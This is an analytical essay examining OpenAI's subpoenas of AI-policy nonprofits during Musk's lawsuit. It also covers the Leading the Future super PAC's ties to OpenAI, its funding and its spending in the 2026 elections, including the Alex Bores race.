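Quartz reports that on 9 July the court allowed discovery about Musk's bid because the bid might be inconsistent with his own claims. OpenAI had subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, and after four unsuccessful discussions it asked the court to make Meta produce its documents about any bid. Just before the ruling, Malay Mail (2025) reported that Meta wanted OpenAI to get the documents from Musk and xAI, and that Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's "expansive discovery" irrelevant to that phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to reject this.

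The magistrate judge sided with Musk and Meta, and ruled that further discovery on Musk's bid, and on any part Meta and Zuckerberg had in it, must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). In criticism quoted by Field, the court said it was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

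The judge's order did rebuke OpenAI for overreach, and it bears slightly on Encode because request 9 covered the same bid. But neither report mentions a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas, their funders or SB 53. Calvin's description was loose but defensible, since he said the judge was criticising OpenAI "more broadly". Mowshowitz was wrong to treat the order as a judgment on what OpenAI had asked of Encode.

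### Suspicion, rhetoric or careless lawyers?

OpenAI's executives may really have believed that Musk was behind their critics. Catherine Bracy, an advocate who had dealt with the company, told Shugerman that it seemed "very paranoid about Elon Musk". The Decoder quotes Calvin's impression that the company had "a hard time believing" that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. But the evidence was weak. Emily Dreyfuss, whom Mowshowitz quotes alongside Shugerman, called it "often extremely thin". OpenAI nonetheless filed a complaint with California's political ethics regulator, accusing CANI of breaking lobbying law and hiding ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. Filing a complaint that a regulator can check is some sign of sincerity, but it is also another way to pressure a small group.

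Mowshowitz preferred to think the conspiracy talk was rhetoric, citing the story that Lehane had invented the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy". Readers corrected him about the phrase, and their correction also weakens his inference. Lehane's 1995 memo described how conspiracy theories about the Clintons spread, using claims about the death of the White House lawyer Vince Foster as its main example. It grouped some true stories with the false ones, but it did not accuse the right of conspiring. Mowshowitz also offers no evidence that Lehane was involved in the subpoenas.

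Lee suggested a third possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Neither he nor Mowshowitz thought this was much of an excuse. Mowshowitz wrote that a company is responsible for what its lawyers do, especially when it has a record of such incidents. Whoever drafted the subpoenas seems to have at least studied the targets, since Encode's covered SB 53 while LASST's covered SB 1047 and AB 501. But outside lawyers could have learned about those bills from the groups' websites.

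Suspicion of Musk explains most of the requests well enough, and careless drafting could explain the one about SB 53. But careless drafting cannot explain Kwon's reaction. He had the full text, published it, and called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". From then on, OpenAI was defending the breadth of the request, whoever had drafted it.

At least one senior employee publicly disagreed with that position. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but he thought OpenAI could fight him over things that were already public. He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

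Achiam compared the episode with a crisis in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their equity. OpenAI then backed down. Mowshowitz also contrasted the two episodes, and said that a prompt apology from Altman would about halve his concern over the subpoenas. One of his readers questioned this, arguing that Altman apologises after each scandal, nothing changes inside the company, and another scandal follows a few months later. The objection has some merit, although in 2024 OpenAI backed down as well as apologising.

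### The verdict and after

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The jury did not decide whether the restructuring was lawful, and it had no reason to consider who had funded OpenAI's critics.

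No public evidence has emerged that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose OpenAI. He did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, but the gift was public and came long before the dispute. The documents about Zuckerberg concern the failed bid.

OpenAI has not publicly apologised for the subpoenas either, and it has kept up its accusations against Musk. Three weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI cites press reports of a smear campaign by Musk "and his intermediaries". The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI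 Foundation, the charity at the top of the restructured company.

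## Was the super PAC OpenAI's, and what did its money do?

In August 2025, while OpenAI was lobbying Newsom over SB 53, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In *OpenAI #14*, Mowshowitz wrote that Lehane was "central to the creation" of the group, and that OpenAI's part in it therefore went far beyond a donation from its president, Greg Brockman. He also wrote that the group would oppose all state attempts to regulate AI "in any way for any reason".

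### Did it oppose every state law?

The group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, described their aims in milder terms. They promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. They complained of a "patchwork of regulation", and the group later said it would back candidates of either party who wanted a national regulatory framework.

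Support for national rules does not refute Mowshowitz's claim, which was about the states. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state ones, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Mowshowitz had pointed out that the only federal proposal to gain any real support would have banned state rules without replacing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a ten-year ban of this kind had been supported by both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders became Leading the Future's largest donors.

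The group's choice of targets fits his claim less well. It spent $8.2 million opposing candidates in the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's federal filings. Nearly all of that money went toward opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Micah Lasher, who ran against Bores for a seat in Congress, had co-sponsored the same bill, but the network did not target him. Bores told Lapowsky, in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, that the group had announced its campaign against him so early in order to "scare anyone else from taking action".

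By June 2026 the group had endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill. The RAISE Act was milder by then, because Governor Kathy Hochul had rewritten it to resemble SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. Mowshowitz's description was close to the truth in 2025, when the group wanted Congress to override state laws wholesale, but it was out of date by the following summer.

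### How close was OpenAI to it?

Lehane had earlier helped set up a similar group, Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to defeat politicians the industry disliked. Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake's model, and Vlasto had been its spokesman. Before Fairshake, Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and then ran policy at Airbnb while it fought local housing rules. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took charge of its global policy that August.

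Mowshowitz relied on a secondhand summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and that summary called the super PAC "in part the brainchild" of Lehane. The Journal itself reported only that he had been "involved in initial conversations" about promoting policies that would suit the industry. Its wording appears in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025).

Later reporting came closer to Mowshowitz's version. Transformer wrote that Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating the super PACs and the nonprofit arm. It also wrote that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help run the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, and OpenAI acknowledges that the founders consulted him. This evidence doesn't fully support the word "central", but the word would be fair if Lehane did choose one of the two leaders.

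Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC $12.5 million on 12 September 2025, around the time Mowshowitz published his post. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each. The Brockmans supplied about a third of the super PAC's money, and the two investors supplied nearly all the rest. Greg Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. OpenAI told Lapowsky that this donation was personal.

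OpenAI's fullest denial is *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), dated 1 June. OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". The statement did not mention Lehane or take a position on state AI laws or on whether Congress should override them, the issue on which Leading the Future had campaigned. It offered only general support for "thoughtful regulation", testing and strong safety standards. OpenAI had recently been more specific elsewhere, endorsing SB 315 and suggesting that this bill, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could set the standard for federal law.

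Some OpenAI staff had wanted the company to distance itself from the super PAC. One employee told Transformer that colleagues had pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship at a tense meeting in May. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said, "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF." OpenAI employees had made 21 contributions to Bores by early June, totaling $57,500, according to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

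Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, gave a different account of the funding. He told Transformer by text on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the leaders divided their work, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Transformer combined the two messages and reported that he had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". This reading is natural, but Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman.

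Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. The super PAC's published donor lists show no gift from OpenAI, which supports the denials. But Build American AI, the nonprofit arm, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check what Leamer said about his own group. He also said that Leading the Future funds the group, so some of the Brockmans' money may have reached it indirectly.

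Whether the super PAC was "OpenAI's" depends on whether the company paid for it, designed it, directed it or benefited from it. There is no good evidence that the company paid, apart from Leamer's first message. Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, helped design it, and the company cannot easily treat that as a private matter because influencing AI policy is his job.

There is little evidence that OpenAI directed the group. Having "a say" can mean much less than control. Earlier in 2026, Lapowsky cited a report in The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. OpenAI said in June that he had no current involvement. Both statements could have been true when they were made.

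OpenAI stood to benefit from a campaign against state laws that would bind it, but so did its competitors. The super PAC's later endorsements suggest OpenAI's influence more strongly, because they followed OpenAI's change of position and went against Andreessen Horowitz's position. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI may have influenced the super PAC, or the super PAC's leaders may have noticed that fighting AI safety laws was unpopular.

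### Pledged, raised and spent

Mowshowitz called Leading the Future a "$100 million PAC", using the figure its founders had announced. The network later claimed to have raised much more, but its federal filings show less.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | Funding announced at the launch |
| January 2026 | $125 million | What the whole network, including nonprofits, said it had raised in 2025 |
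| January 2026 | About $50 million | What the main super PAC reported receiving in 2025 |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | What the network said it had raised to date |
| December 2026 | $75.1 million | What the main super PAC had reported receiving for the 2026 elections |
| December 2026 | $37.6 million | What the network had reported spending for and against candidates |

The January figures come from NOTUS and the April claim from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, raised only about $750,000 from outside donors. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million appears to count a $5 million transfer between the committees twice. Counting it once leaves about $64 million of the claimed $140 million outside the super PACs' filings. Some of that may have gone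 to the nonprofit arm and some may have been pledges, but the public cannot tell how much.

The main rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who favour stronger AI rules. It had received $20 million from Anthropic by March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Even with that condition, a gift for other work can free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's corporate funding of Public First is better documented than any corporate funding of Leading the Future by OpenAI.

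### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements accused him of helping deportations because he had once worked at Palantir, a data company with a contract from the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left because of that contract. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC network's donors, had co-founded Palantir.

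The group had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By 4 June, Transformer's tracker listed $4.17 million against him and $5.5 million for him. Both sides spent far more in the last three weeks.

Journalists' final totals differ mainly because they include different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts about $8 million spent against Bores and $19 million spent by all the AI super PACs that supported him, including You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds. Sledge counts only the two main networks and gets $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest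 general election bet of the midterms*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million. The choice of groups does not obviously explain that difference. On every count, Bores's supporters comfortably outspent Leading the Future.

Bores still lost on 23 June. Lasher won with 39% of the vote and told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. He supported the RAISE Act and a moratorium on building data centres, so although Leading the Future's target lost, the seat went to another supporter of AI regulation. The super PAC may not have caused Bores's defeat. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

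Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was not neutral, and the millions that other groups spent promoting Bores could also explain the rise. But the attacks came before that spending, and Bores might not have attracted so much money without them. Vlasto did not claim credit for the result, but said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

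### The November results

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the journalist Molly White counts twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. The candidates favoured by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of them. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but the crypto industry spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan, much of it on primaries.

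Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent about $5 million on her, including money for her primary runoff, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The group also spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary in North Carolina, which she won in March before losing in November. After the March primaries, Hunt said that Buckhout and two winning Texas candidates "will be champions for innovation in Congress", and Axios described their seats as all but guaranteed.

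Public First had mixed results too. Its network spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost the general election. It also spent $600,000 opposing a Colorado Republican, whom the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated. Several other losses on White's list, including Susan Collins's in Maine, involved a conservative AI group outside both networks.

Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by the two AI networks had gone to contested general election races. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto PACs give modest sums to near-certain winners to reward loyalty and raise the PACs' own success rates. A high success rate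 achieved this way is weak evidence that the money changed any result.

The competitive losses are also hard to interpret. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that half of Leading the Future's candidate spending supported Republicans and that Democrats won control of Congress. Graham might have lost even without AI money in her race. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it supported also did badly in that election.

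### Did it influence legislators?

Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that these PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". If he is right, Leading the Future could lose a race and still get what it wanted. A legislator who saw it spend $8 million against Bores might drop a bill, weaken it or never write it, which election results wouldn't show. Candidates it helped win safe seats might also be more willing to talk to it.

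The strategy depends on legislators being afraid. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake could frighten politicians because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. The evidence that they care this much is mixed. A survey that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although its importance had risen the most. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre over its water or electricity use without having a view on safety laws.

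At least some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his June primary for the state Senate after criticising AI super PAC money and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Lasher campaigned on AI safety in the same race where Leading the Future was making an example of Bores. Legislators who quietly gave up on a bill would be much harder to find. Votes in Congress on overriding state AI laws would be more informative than the election results, especially if members who had opposed this changed sides after receiving the group's support. Congress had already rejected two attempts to limit state AI laws in 2025, before the group had spent much on elections.
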